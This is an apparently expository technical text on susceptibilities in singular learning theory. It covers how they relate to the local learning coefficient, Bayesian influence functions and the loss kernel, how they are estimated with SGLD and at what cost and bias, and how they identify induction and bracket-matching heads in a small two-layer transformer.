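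To calculate λ, one first separates the r directions in which the loss curves quadratically, which contribute r/2. The remaining function starts at cubic or higher order. Resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, guarantees that there are new variables in which this function is locally a product of powers. Ignoring a factor that the change of variables can introduce, a variable with exponent k gives a candidate value 1/k. Then λ is r/2 plus the smallest candidate, and m is the number of variables that attain this smallest value. The function u²v² is already a product of powers, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at the centre of the cross, whereas two weights at a non-degenerate minimum would give λ = 1.

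The convergence can be slow. The theorem bounds the error in t⟨K⟩ by a term of order 1/log t, and 1/log t is still about 0.14 at t = 1,000. An estimate at a realistic temperature may therefore differ noticeably from the theoretical λ, even if the sampling is perfect.

An observable that measures the geometry around a whole set of minima should be zero everywhere on that set, as K is. The per-token losses, minus their values at w*, are zero across the set only if all the minima make the same predictions. If some minima predict a token differently, that token's loss varies along the set, so its variance does not shrink as t grows.

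### How far a susceptibility is a rate of change of complexity

The estimate of a component's refined LLC is t(⟨L⟩_C − L(w*)), which is t times the difference between the average component loss and the loss at w*. Baker and colleagues therefore describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the refined LLC as the data shift.

The approximation involves one substantial omission. When the data move from q to q_h, two things change: the posterior, and the loss that the LLC averages over it. Differentiating the estimate at h = 0 gives

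dλ/dh = t²χ + t⟨ΔL − ΔL(w*)⟩_C,

where χ is the ordinary covariance within the component's posterior, with a minus sign. The first term is the effect of moving the posterior while keeping the original loss. The second is the effect of measuring with the new loss while the posterior stays where it is. To derive their link, Baker and colleagues let the observable change with h, whereas the susceptibility they estimate keeps the original loss and so captures only the first term.

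At a non-degenerate minimum, the two terms must cancel at leading order, with or without a cubic term, because the LLC there is half the number of weights whatever the data. The structured response described on the previous pages therefore comes entirely from the fixed-loss observable.

At a degenerate minimum the two terms need not cancel, and the susceptibility can have the opposite sign to the change in the LLC estimate. Suppose the original excess loss is w⁴ and the loss on the probe is w⁴ + w². At t = 100, moving 1 per cent of the data to the probe lowers t times the average original excess loss from 0.25 to 0.234, because the extra w² term narrows the posterior. The LLC estimate, which uses the new loss, rises to 0.266. In the limit of large t, the LLC jumps from 1/4 to 1/2 for any positive amount h of probe data, because w⁴ + hw² has a non-degenerate minimum. The LLC therefore has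 a finite rate of change here only when t is finite. A negative susceptibility means that the new data lower the component's average original excess loss, and does not show that the component is becoming simpler.

For a component smaller than the whole network, the estimated response contains both the covariance within the component and a second term. This term is ⟨K⟩_C multiplied by the difference between ΔL averaged over the full posterior and ΔL averaged over the component's own posterior. Since ⟨K⟩_C is about λ_C/t, where λ_C is the component's refined LLC, the second term can be larger than the covariance by a factor of about λ_C. That factor is 500 at a non-degenerate minimum if the component has 1,000 weights. The response of a large head may therefore mostly reflect the difference between the token's average loss when all the weights vary and its average loss when only the head's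 weights vary. Both averages depend on the same curvature and cubic terms, so the response still depends on the geometry of the loss, including its geometry in the weights outside the head.

### Per-token losses on both sides

When the observable is the loss on a single example, the covariance becomes the Bayesian influence function mentioned earlier. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, used it to find the training examples that most affect a given prediction. For two examples z and z′ it is

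BIF(z, z′) = −Cov[ℓ_z, ℓ_z′].

Both losses usually have non-zero gradients, so the leading term at a non-degenerate minimum is the classical influence function. The next term multiplies the two losses' curvatures. For a trained network, Kreer and colleagues add the usual penalty on distance from the checkpoint, with strength γ. The leading term then contains the inverse of H + γI, where I is the identity matrix. Users of classical influence functions make the same correction, called damping, to invert the Hessian. In a direction with no curvature, the variance at this order is 1/γ, so in both the Bayesian and classical methods the choice of γ partly determines how much the flattest directions count.

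In their main experiment, Kreer and colleagues tested the covariances against real retraining. They trained ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, on the small labelled photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They then retrained it on many random subsets and measured how well the predicted losses on a fixed set of query images correlated with the actual losses. The Bayesian method performed about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical influence function that simplifies the Hessian layer by layer. It was slightly better when the pool of training examples was small and slightly worse, within the margin of error, when it was large. Both methods predicted the losses better than two gradient-based methods that need less computation.

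This is stronger evidence for the covariance approach than refitting a Bayesian model, because ordinary training produced the outcomes. But it supports susceptibilities only indirectly. Covariances between two examples appear at order 1/t and the response of the excess loss at order 1/t², so a sampler can estimate the covariances well and still miss the response. Results were also worse on language models. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, their method did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

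In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) reverse the sign and compute the covariance of the losses for every pair of inputs in a collection, whether or not the network trained on them. A large positive value means that the same changes to the weights help or harm the predictions for both inputs. Averaging a row of this matrix, the loss kernel, over the training distribution gives the covariance between one input's loss and the population loss. Up to sign and centring, this is the whole-network susceptibility. The loss kernel therefore contains detail that the average removes, including the terms of order 1/t.

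Separate modules should produce zero covariances between examples. Suppose one set of weights handles task A and a separate set handles task B, so that the loss on each task depends only on its own set. The total loss is then a sum of two parts that share no weights, so the posterior is a product of two independent distributions, and the covariance between the loss on an example of A and the loss on an example of B is zero.

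Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97 to perfect accuracy. They computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task, and drew a map that places inputs with highly correlated losses close together. Addition and division formed separate clusters, and the trivial divisions of zero formed a small third one. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were often much larger.

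The experiment shows that the kernel can recover a division between tasks without task labels. But part of that division came from the design, since each task had its own input vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms. Zero covariance also doesn't prove that two mechanisms use different weights. In the symmetric valley above, w and w² have zero covariance even though both depend on the same weight. Adam and colleagues therefore call their result consistent with separate mechanisms, and note that real networks may not divide their weights so neatly.

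### Changing the temperature instead of the data

The remaining choice is to leave the data alone and change how strongly the posterior penalises loss. For any observable φ that does not itself depend on t, the same calculation as for a data shift gives

d⟨φ⟩/dt = −Cov[φ, L].

If φ is the relative loss of a token, the right-hand side equals the whole-network susceptibility to that token. The response of the excess loss to slightly more of a token therefore equals the response of that token's relative loss to a slightly higher inverse temperature. A token has a negative susceptibility if its loss falls faster than the average as the posterior tightens around the minimum.

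In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (March 2026), Plummer used this identity to study how the posterior reorganises over a wide range of temperatures, varying only β and keeping the number of examples fixed. Plummer uses "susceptibility" for β times the variance of an observable, which measures how much the observable fluctuates at a given temperature, and looks for peaks in this quantity like those that mark phase transitions in physics.

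The experiments cover three models with degenerate minima:

| Model | Source of the degeneracy | Observable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two Gaussians with means μ and −μ | Swapping the components changes nothing | Size of μ |
| Regression with a low-rank coefficient matrix | Many pairs of factors give the same matrix | Second singular value of the matrix |
| Network with 10 hidden units | Units can be swapped, rescaled or redundant | Effective number of active units |

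In each model, the fluctuations peaked at an intermediate temperature. In the regression, the second singular value shrank toward zero as β increased, effectively lowering the matrix's rank, and the peak came near the temperature where this happened. In the neural network, the effective number of active units fell, and Plummer interprets the peak as the point where configurations with different numbers of units coexist. A measure of how much the model's predictions vary across the posterior declined over the same range.

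Plummer presents these small demonstrations as illustrative. A peak on its own is also weak evidence of reorganisation. In a model with one weight, a standard Gaussian prior and a log-likelihood of −kw²/2, the posterior is a single Gaussian at every temperature, yet β times the variance of w² is 2β/(1 + kβ)², which rises to a peak at β = 1/k and then falls. This peak occurs without any reorganisation, because the observable w² has zero slope at the minimum. To count as a transition, a peak would have to be distinguishable from the one that such a smooth model produces.

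Plummer argues that observables should depend only on the model's predictions, so that redundant settings of the weights cannot affect the result. The effective number of units in the neural network experiment does not meet this standard. Splitting one hidden unit into two identical units, each with half the output weight, leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the count from one to two. The peak may therefore partly reflect how the weights are divided among equivalent units. The component loss has a related problem, since moving a function from one head to another can change both heads' responses without changing the network's predictions.

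## Estimating susceptibilities from a trained network

The covariance formula uses averages over a posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead estimate these averages by sampling weights near the checkpoint and recording the losses. They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method proposed by Welling and Teh in 2011 that adds random noise to the steps of gradient descent.

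### The procedure

Baker and colleagues draw weights from the local posterior

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L_n is the empirical loss and ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the checkpoint. The second term is the penalty on distance, which acts as a Gaussian pull of strength γ toward the checkpoint. The procedure is as follows.

1. Take a trained checkpoint w* and choose γ, nβ and a step size ε.
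2. For each component, hold all the other weights at their trained values and run an SGLD chain on the component's weights alone.
3. Run a separate chain in which every weight can move.
4. At each draw from each chain, record the empirical loss and the loss on every probe token.
5. Combine the recorded losses into a covariance, and average the result over several repetitions of the chains.

Elliott and Murfet write the update for a component's weights v, with the other weights held at u*, as

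v_(t+1) = v_t − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_m(u*, v_t) + γ(v_t − v*)] + η_t.

Here L_m is the loss on a random minibatch of m examples, ∇ is the gradient with respect to v, and η_t is Gaussian noise with variance ε for each weight. The gradient term lowers the loss, the pull limits the distance from v*, and the noise keeps the weights from settling. If the steps are small enough, the chain visits each region of weights roughly in proportion to its probability under the local posterior.

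For each draw from the component's chain, let K_t be the excess loss L_n(u*, v_t) − L_n(w*), and let B_t be the probe token's loss minus the empirical loss. Let B′_s be the same relative loss at the s-th draw from the unrestricted chain. With r draws from the component's chain and r′ from the unrestricted one, the estimate is

χ̂ = −(1/r) Σ_t K_t B_t + [(1/r) Σ_t K_t] · [(1/r′) Σ_s B′_s].

This is a hybrid covariance because the average of B in the last bracket comes from the other chain. An ordinary covariance would use the average from the component's own chain. A made-up example with four draws shows how much the difference can matter.

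| Draw from the component's chain | Excess loss K | Relative loss B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.0220 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.15 | 0.0345 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.30 | 0.0780 |
| Mean | 0.04 | 1.20 | 0.04925 |

If the unrestricted chain gives an average relative loss of 1.25, the estimate is −0.04925 + 0.04 × 1.25 = +0.00075. The ordinary covariance would use 1.20 instead of 1.25 and give −0.00125, so a 4 per cent difference in one average changes the sign of the estimated response.

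### Settings and costs

For their transformer with 3 million weights, Baker and colleagues ran four chains with γ = 300, nβ = 30 and ε = 0.001. They took 200 draws per chain with minibatches of 64 when the probe was a whole dataset, and 100 draws with minibatches of 16 for single tokens.

An inverse temperature of 30 is very low. The loss is an average per token, so an ordinary Bayesian posterior would weight it this strongly after about 30 tokens of text, whereas the training set has a million contexts of 1,024 tokens each. The posterior used here therefore gives appreciable probability to weights that predict noticeably worse than the trained ones, and it stays near the trained weights largely because of the pull towards them.

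The pull also weakens the dominance of flat directions. In a direction where the loss has curvature a, the posterior's variance is about 1/(nβa + γ), which here is 1/(30a + 300). The loss therefore narrows the posterior more than the pull does only where the curvature exceeds 10. A direction of curvature 1 contributes ten times as much to a covariance as one of curvature 100, rather than the hundred times it would without the pull.

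The cost of one checkpoint, as Baker and colleagues estimate it, scales like

mC(T + kF),

where m is the number of components, C is the number of draws (of the order of 100), T is the cost of a training step, k is the number of probe datasets and F is the cost of a forward pass, in which the network makes predictions without updating its weights. If a training step costs as much as three forward passes, which is typical, then with 13 probe datasets more than four fifths of the computing goes into evaluating the probes and not into moving the weights. Single-token probes are cheaper than they sound, since one pass through a context of 1,024 tokens gives the losses on all 1,023 continuations. Each further component, however, needs its own chain.

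| Computation | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| 3M-parameter model, dataset probes, 29 checkpoints | 10 A100 GPUs for about 20 hours each |
| 3M-parameter model, token probes, final checkpoint of four training runs | 16 A100 GPUs for 50 hours each |
| Pythia-410M, all 384 attention heads, one checkpoint | About $2,000 |
| Pythia-1.4B, all 384 attention heads, one checkpoint | About $5,000 |

The first two rows come to 200 and 800 GPU-hours. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed responses for six models with up to 1.4 billion weights from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They did not log the GPU-hours, but the running time was at most five days.

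Baker and colleagues see no practical obstacle to models with 10 billion weights. They also note that following a model through training, with checkpoints spaced more widely as training goes on, tends to cost about as much as training it. Larger models have more heads, and each pass costs more, so a model with 100 times the weights of Pythia-1.4B and ten times the heads would cost about 1,000 times as much by this formula, or $5 million per checkpoint at the same prices. Baker and colleagues have preliminary evidence that a small fraction of the heads may be enough, which would greatly lower that figure.

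### From the population to a finite dataset

Elliott and Murfet's primer lists three approximations used to estimate a susceptibility. Researchers replace the population loss with the empirical loss, the full posterior with one restricted to the component, and exact averages with averages over SGLD draws.

The definition uses the population loss because a data distribution can change smoothly, as q does when it becomes q_h. A fixed dataset has no such smooth family of neighbours, but one can change how much each of its examples counts. Give example i a weight ρ_i in the loss, with all weights equal to 1 at the start. A posterior average then changes with ρ_i at the rate

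∂⟨φ⟩/∂ρ_i = −β Cov[φ, ℓ_i],

where ℓ_i is the loss on the example and the covariance is under the empirical posterior. If some weights rise and others fall so that their total stays the same, subtracting L_n from each ℓ_i changes nothing, and the covariance becomes the empirical susceptibility. This identity is exact for any finite dataset. So even without a population, an ideal sampler would measure something definite, namely the effect of counting an example slightly more.

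Showing that this number is close to the population susceptibility is harder. When Adam and colleagues introduced the loss kernel in 2025, they could only suggest that a population version might exist and that the empirical kernel might converge to it. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove that the estimator is consistent for a broad class of observables, including the component loss. That is, the difference between the empirical and population values of the hybrid covariance tends to zero in probability as nβ → ∞ and β → 0. Under a stronger condition on how often very large losses occur, the estimator is also asymptotically unbiased, which means that its average error tends to zero.

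The proof uses a coupling kernel, which is the hybrid covariance between the observable's contribution from an example x and the loss on an example x′. Averaging this kernel over pairs of examples, with weights that reflect the change in the data, gives the susceptibility. Near a minimum, resolution of singularities turns the loss into a product of powers, for which Elliott and Murfet can calculate how fast each average shrinks as nβ grows. The particular examples in the dataset affect these averages through a random term multiplied by √β, so β has to tend to zero even though nβ grows without limit. Watanabe's choice of β = 1/log n in another estimation problem satisfies both conditions. With a million examples, it gives a β of about 0.07 and an nβ of about 72,000.

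The theorem requires the model's probabilities to be analytic functions of the weights, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. It also requires the average squared excess loss per example to be at most a fixed multiple of the average excess loss. The second condition can fail if a network has several equally good minima that predict some tokens differently, because the individual losses then differ between the minima even though the average loss is the same.

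A more serious limitation for this application is that the theorem bounds an absolute error. For the component loss at a minimum, the population susceptibility tends to zero in the same limit, so a formula that always returned zero would also satisfy the theorem. Users need a small error relative to the response, which consistency in this sense doesn't guarantee. The intermediate steps match the leading term of each average, but a susceptibility is a difference of averages, in which leading terms can cancel.

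The settings in use, with nβ = 30, are also far from the limit. The pull is stronger than the loss in all the flatter directions, whereas in the theorem the prior stays fixed and matters less as nβ grows. The theorem shows that the estimator has a sensible target in models with degenerate minima, where the classical influence function doesn't exist, but it doesn't provide error bars for an experiment on Pythia.

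### From the full posterior to one component

Holding the other weights at their trained values also changes the scale of the estimate. Let Z_full be the integral of the unnormalised posterior over all the weights, and Z_C the same integral over only the component's weights, with the others held at u*. The hybrid covariance equals the susceptibility as originally defined, multiplied by Z_full/Z_C. Nobody computes this ratio, which would require two very high-dimensional integrals, so the raw estimates for two heads are on different, unknown scales.

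The ratio depends on the component but not on the token, which is why standardisation removes it. Arrange the responses in a matrix with one row per token and one column per component. If x_i is the true response to token i, the column contains cx_i for some unknown positive c. The column's mean is cx̄ and its standard deviation is cs, where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the true responses, so

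(cx_i − cx̄)/(cs) = (x_i − x̄)/s.

In the paper on estimators, Elliott and Murfet state that standardising a family of observables removes the ratio exactly when all of them vary the same set of weights. This seems to conflict with their primer, where standardising works for every component. The results differ because standardising across several components for one token averages over different ratios, while standardising each column across tokens involves only one ratio.

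Subtracting the column mean also removes a bias caused by batch noise. The formula contains the empirical loss twice, in K and in B. If each draw's loss comes from a fresh random batch, the batch noise is multiplied by itself and adds the same positive amount to every token's estimate in the column.

Standardisation can also amplify noise. A head with hardly any real response still has some sampling noise, and dividing by its small standard deviation gives that noise the same spread as another head's signal. The matrix then no longer shows which columns to trust.

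Gordon and colleagues then subtract the mean of each row, because a response common to all heads would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. When all the components share a single unrestricted chain, an error in a token's average relative loss affects every head in the same direction, in proportion to the head's average excess loss. Subtracting the row mean also removes the part of this error that the heads share. But it changes the meaning of the sign, since a head that expresses a token less strongly than the other heads do now gets a positive value.

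The two chains explore neighbourhoods of different sizes. With γ = 300, each weight has a variance of about 1/300 where the loss is flat. If the loss were flat everywhere, a chain over 3 million weights would typically be at a distance of about 100 from the checkpoint, and a chain over a component with 30,000 weights about 10. Curvature reduces both distances, but a token's average loss may still differ considerably between the two neighbourhoods.

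### How accurate is the sampling?

Elliott and Murfet's consistency theorem assumes exact draws from the posterior. SGLD gives approximate ones, and Baker and colleagues call the quality of this approximation the main limitation of their method. They add that the effect of the sampler's settings on the estimates is poorly understood.

We can calculate part of the effect for a single direction in which the loss is exactly quadratic. With P = nβa + γ, the exact variance is 1/P, but the variance of a chain with constant step size ε settles at 1/[P(1 − εP/4)]. Successive positions in the chain have correlation 1 − εP/2. Baker and colleagues' settings give the following values.

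| Curvature a | Share of the restoring force due to the pull | Correlation between successive draws | Variance relative to the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 17% | 0.10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 9% | −0.65 | 5.71 |

In flat directions the chain spreads 8 per cent too widely, which is tolerable. In steep directions the error is large, and above a curvature of about 123 the steps overshoot so far that the chain diverges. Running the chain for longer doesn't help, because the error comes from the step size. Elliott and Murfet cite Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, who showed more generally that SGLD with a constant step size has a bias that does not vanish.

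Smaller steps reduce the bias but make successive draws more alike. At the present step size, if every step counts as a draw, 100 draws in a flat direction give about as much information about the average position as 8 independent ones, so four chains give about as much as 32. With 32 independent draws, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.18, so the susceptibility will be very uncertain for a token whose loss is weakly related to the component's excess loss. Halving the step size would cut the bias from 8 per cent to 4 per cent, but it would also halve the number of effectively independent draws.

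Averaging over many tokens helps somewhat, and most conclusions in this literature come from patterns across thousands of tokens. But all tokens share the same draws. If two tokens' losses rise and fall together, chance fluctuations in each head's chain shift their estimates by similar amounts. The two tokens can then have similar susceptibility vectors even if neither has any real response. Their similarity would show that the same changes in weights affect both tokens, but not which heads respond. New chains would again shift both tokens' estimates together, so finding the same groups of tokens again would not show that the responses are real. A better check is whether each component's responses agree between independent sets of chains.

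The theory treats w* as a minimum of the loss, but training stops somewhere near one. Elliott and Murfet point out that this gap affects all applications of singular learning theory to neural networks. It matters here because the reference value L_n(w*) does not cancel in the hybrid covariance, as it would in an ordinary one. If the true minimum in the four-draw example lies 0.01 below the loss at the checkpoint, every excess loss measured from the minimum is 0.01 larger, and the estimate rises from 0.00075 to 0.00125. The error depends on the difference between a token's averages in the two chains, so it varies by token, and standardising the columns does not remove it.

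Elliott and Murfet note that degenerate loss landscapes probably violate the assumptions behind proofs that SGLD eventually samples a whole posterior correctly, so existing theory offers little reassurance about such networks. They cite Hitchcock and Hoogland's *From Global to Local* (2025), which argues for studying how well samplers explore the neighbourhood of a single point and provides empirical benchmarks for this. A benchmark for susceptibilities would need to test more than average losses. In the symmetric one-weight valley, for instance, a sampler that slightly favours one side can get the average excess loss right but give a nonzero covariance when the exact value is zero.

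For larger models, the evidence on sampling is indirect. Gordon and colleagues used preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size to each weight and so should cope better with a mix of steep and flat directions. They still found fewer groups of similar tokens in the larger Pythia models than in the smallest one, and gave the difficulty of sampling in more dimensions as one possible reason. Kreer and colleagues also blamed sampling for their weaker results on Pythia-14M.

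The most direct internal check is still the close agreement that Baker and colleagues found between averaged per-token values and responses to whole datasets. The two sets of estimates used different numbers of draws and different batch sizes, so the agreement also suggests that neither choice matters much for a dataset's average response. But it gives little evidence about single tokens, whose errors can partly cancel in the averages, and it does not test γ, nβ and ε, which were the same throughout. Testing these settings would mean repeating the estimates over a range of values and checking whether the standardised matrix stays the same. Even a stable matrix would describe only one checkpoint, not how the network would respond to further training.

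## Finding groups of attention heads in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues use the term "structural inference" for working out a network's internal organisation from its response matrix. They posted their first attempt in April 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They chose a small transformer whose heads three of them had already classified with other colleagues, so they could check the result head by head.

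### A model with labelled heads

The transformer has two layers with eight heads each and was trained for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. Its vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, a tenth the size of GPT-2's, so many ordinary words are split into fragments, such as "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength".

The labels come from *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* by Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024). For each head, they replaced the output with its average, found the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checked what kind of pattern each token completed. They also used scores based on where each head attends. In the table, 1:6 means head 6 in layer 1, counting both from zero.

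| Label | Heads | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the preceding token, the first step of induction |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost entirely to the current token |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue a repeated sequence |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 and 1:0 to 1:5 | Complete common sequences of tokens |

Multigrams are usually three or four tokens long and may contain gaps, as in "prevent ... from". "Multigram head" is partly a leftover category, since Wang and colleagues gave this label to every head that fit no other category. Three of the multigram heads (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) specialise in Dyck patterns, in which an opening element needs a closing one, as with brackets.

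### From a matrix to components

Baker and colleagues used 13 subsets of the Pile as probe datasets, including computer code, court opinions, patents, medical abstracts, mathematics problems and emails from the energy company Enron. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each and estimated every head's per-token susceptibility. This gave one response matrix per layer, with a row for each of the 260,000 tokens and a column for each of the eight heads. They then standardised each column.

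Each token is then a point in a space with eight axes, one per head. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction, called a component, consists of eight head loadings, one weight for each head. A token's score on a component is its position along that direction. A head's response to a token is the sum, over all components, of the token's score times the head's loading.

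Interpreting a component requires reading its heads and tokens together. The component contributes suppression when a token's score and a head's loading have the same sign, making their product positive, and expression when the signs differ. The component's overall sign is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of all its scores and loadings leaves the products unchanged.

For the token side, Baker and colleagues took the tokens with the most extreme scores and calculated the percentage that fitted each of six patterns. They call these percentages data loadings. Five of the patterns are word starts, word parts, word ends, spacing and right delimiters, which are mostly closing brackets. The sixth is the induction pattern, a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the context and whose second token follows the first at most 5 per cent of the time in ordinary text. They also give the frequency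 of each pattern in each dataset, because a pattern that is common everywhere will also be common among the extreme tokens.

| Component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Heads | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | All about equally positive | Positive: word ends, induction patterns, right delimiters. Negative: word starts, spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Positive: 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6, 1:7. Negative: the rest | Positive: word ends. Negative: induction patterns |
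| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Positive: five heads, including 0:7, 1:3, 1:4 and 1:5 | Negative: right delimiters |

Baker and colleagues justify using PCA with a theory in which the response matrix is the product of two matrices, one relating the probes to patterns in the data and the other relating those patterns to the heads. The principal components would then be mixtures of these patterns.

### A response that all heads share

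The heads in each layer respond almost identically. When a component with equal loadings on eight heads accounts for 95.34 per cent of the variance, the average correlation between two heads is about 0.95. In layer 1, the average correlation is 0.99. So for most purposes, one head's response to a token is enough to predict the responses of the other heads in its layer.

Baker and colleagues interpret this shared response as word segmentation, the task of finding word boundaries in a stream of tokens. They note that infants face the same problem early in learning a language. The tokens fit this interpretation, since word starts and spaces lie at one end of the component and word ends at the other.

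Under the usual reading of the signs, however, all sixteen heads in the network suppress the ends of words, even though a fragment such as "ength" is easy to predict after "wa" and "vel". It would be strange for training to produce such a network.

There may be a simpler explanation in the estimator. Besides the ordinary covariance within the head's own chain, the hybrid covariance contains the term

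K̄ · (B̄′ − B̄),

where K̄ is the head's average excess loss, B̄ is the token's average relative loss when only that head varies, and B̄′ is the same average when all the weights vary. B̄′ is the same number for every head. If varying a single head changes most tokens' losses only a little, B̄ is also nearly the same for every head, and the term differs between heads mainly by the factor K̄, which standardisation removes. When this term is large compared with the covariance, the columns of the matrix will be nearly identical.

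The term is positive for tokens whose loss rises more than average when the whole network is disturbed. Word endings fit this description because the trained network predicts them with near certainty, so their loss can rise a lot. The start of a new word is already hard to predict, so disturbing the weights raises its loss less. On this account, the shared component measures how fragile a prediction is, and "suppression" is a misleading name for it. Recomputing the components with the ordinary covariance would test the idea. Baker and colleagues found a very low correlation between susceptibilities and per-token loss, but this does not rule out the idea, because a token's loss at the checkpoint differs from the rise in its loss under disturbance.

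### The induction circuit

Apart from the shared response, one component stands out in each layer. It accounts for 39 per cent of the remaining variance in layer 0 and 45 per cent in layer 1. If the remaining variance were spread evenly over seven directions, each would account for 14 per cent.

Components are at right angles to each other, and the shared component weights all heads about equally, so the loadings of every later component must sum to roughly zero, with some heads positive and others negative. The finding is that the positive heads in this component are exactly the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in layer 0, and exactly the two induction heads in layer 1. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so a random division would match the known one less than 1 per cent of the time in either layer.

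The token scores are consistent with the grouping of heads. Induction patterns have negative scores, so the component contributes expression to them in the heads that carry out induction and suppression in the others. Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit expresses induction patterns while the remaining heads suppress them, and that the roles reverse for word ends.

Heads "express" a token only relative to the shared response. Suppose the layer 1 loadings are equal within each group, so that they must be about 0.61 for the two induction heads and −0.20 for the six multigram heads. If an induction token lies one standard deviation above the mean on the shared component, this adds about 1.0 to every head's response. If it also lies three standard deviations below the mean on the induction component, which is an extreme value, this subtracts 0.32 from the induction heads'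 responses and adds 0.11 to the multigram heads' responses, for totals of about 0.7 and 1.1. Both totals are positive, so by the sign rule even the induction heads suppress the token, though less than the multigram heads do.

Baker and colleagues plotted each head's responses on patent texts, first for all tokens and then for induction patterns alone. In the second plot, the responses of the layer 1 multigram heads shifted in the positive direction. The responses of 1:6, an induction head, also shifted in that direction, but by less.

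It makes sense that multigram heads respond this way, because the definition of an induction pattern excludes common pairs. The token that completes the pattern is therefore usually not the one that a head trained on common sequences would favour. Context length provides some further support. Baker and colleagues found that each head's average susceptibility generally rises with context length, fastest in the layer 1 multigram heads. Longer contexts contain more earlier pairs that could be repeated, although Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this may not fully explain the rise.

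The current-token head, 0:5, is harder to account for, because neither step of induction requires a head that attends to the current token. Wang and colleagues wrote that they did not yet fully understand what it does, and the main interaction they reported for it, with the multigram heads of layer 1, was temporary. Baker and colleagues nevertheless count 0:5 as part of the induction circuit. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) goes further and defines the circuit to include it. The component matches the circuit perfectly under that definition, but for 0:5 the match is partly a result of the definition. The match may also reflect a real role for 0:5 in induction, but an experiment on the head and induction patterns would have to confirm that.

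The clean division also depends on analysing the layers separately. *Embryology of a Language Model* puts all sixteen heads into one matrix, again with 260,000 rows. The shared component then accounts for 95.19 per cent of the variance and the next one for 2.62 per cent. That second component mainly separates the layers, as its loadings are broadly positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1. The heads of the induction circuit still have the most positive loadings within each layer, but grouping all the heads by sign would recover the two layers instead of the circuit.

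This matters because an induction circuit spans two layers. When each layer is analyzed separately, PCA finds one half of the circuit in each, and Baker and colleagues join the halves because both respond to the same kinds of token. That inference is reasonable, but the analysis does not show that the heads in one layer pass information to those in the other.

### Four networks with different heads

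The best evidence for the induction component comes from repeating the experiment. Baker and colleagues estimated responses for three more networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Wang and colleagues had already identified the relevant heads in each network.

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
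| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

In all four networks, the heads with positive loadings on the second component are the ones in the table, even though their number and positions vary between networks. In seed 2, for example, head 1:0 has a positive loading, whereas in the original network it is a multigram head.

Repeating the analysis in four networks rules out several explanations that a single network could not. An artefact of the architecture would pick out heads in the same positions every time. Chance errors in the sampling chains could produce a spurious component in one network. This is a concern in layer 1, where tokens are spread about a sixteenth as widely along the induction component as along the shared one. But each network needed its own chains, and such errors are unlikely to pick out the right heads in both layers of all four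 networks.

Two other checks are weaker. In one, Baker and colleagues redrew the 20,000 tokens from each dataset ten times and found that the loadings changed little, so the components depend little on which tokens were drawn. But this check can't detect errors in the sampled weights.

Baker and colleagues also applied PCA to the responses to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints during training. The first three components accounted for 85.78, 10.76 and 1.63 per cent of the variance. The second had strongly negative loadings on the six multigram heads of layer 1, which they take as confirming that these heads are separate from the induction heads. But its only strongly positive loading was on head 0:1. The two induction heads loaded strongly on the third component, with the opposite sign to the current-token head. The analysis therefore supports the division within layer 1 but does not recover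 the induction circuit as a group.

### Bracket matching

The third component is less distinct. In each layer it accounts for about a quarter of the variance remaining after the first two, whereas an even split among the six remaining components would give it a sixth. In the sixteen-head matrix, the third to sixth components account for 0.58, 0.33, 0.28 and 0.22 per cent of the variance. When neighbouring components have similar variances, a small change in the data can mix them, so interpreting any one of them is risky.

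Baker and colleagues connect the third component with bracket matching. Right delimiters have strongly negative scores in both layers, and the five heads with positive loadings include all three that Wang and colleagues had labelled as Dyck heads. Five heads drawn at random from the sixteen would include all three about 2 per cent of the time. This overlap is suggestive, but it comes from one of several comparisons Baker and colleagues could have made.

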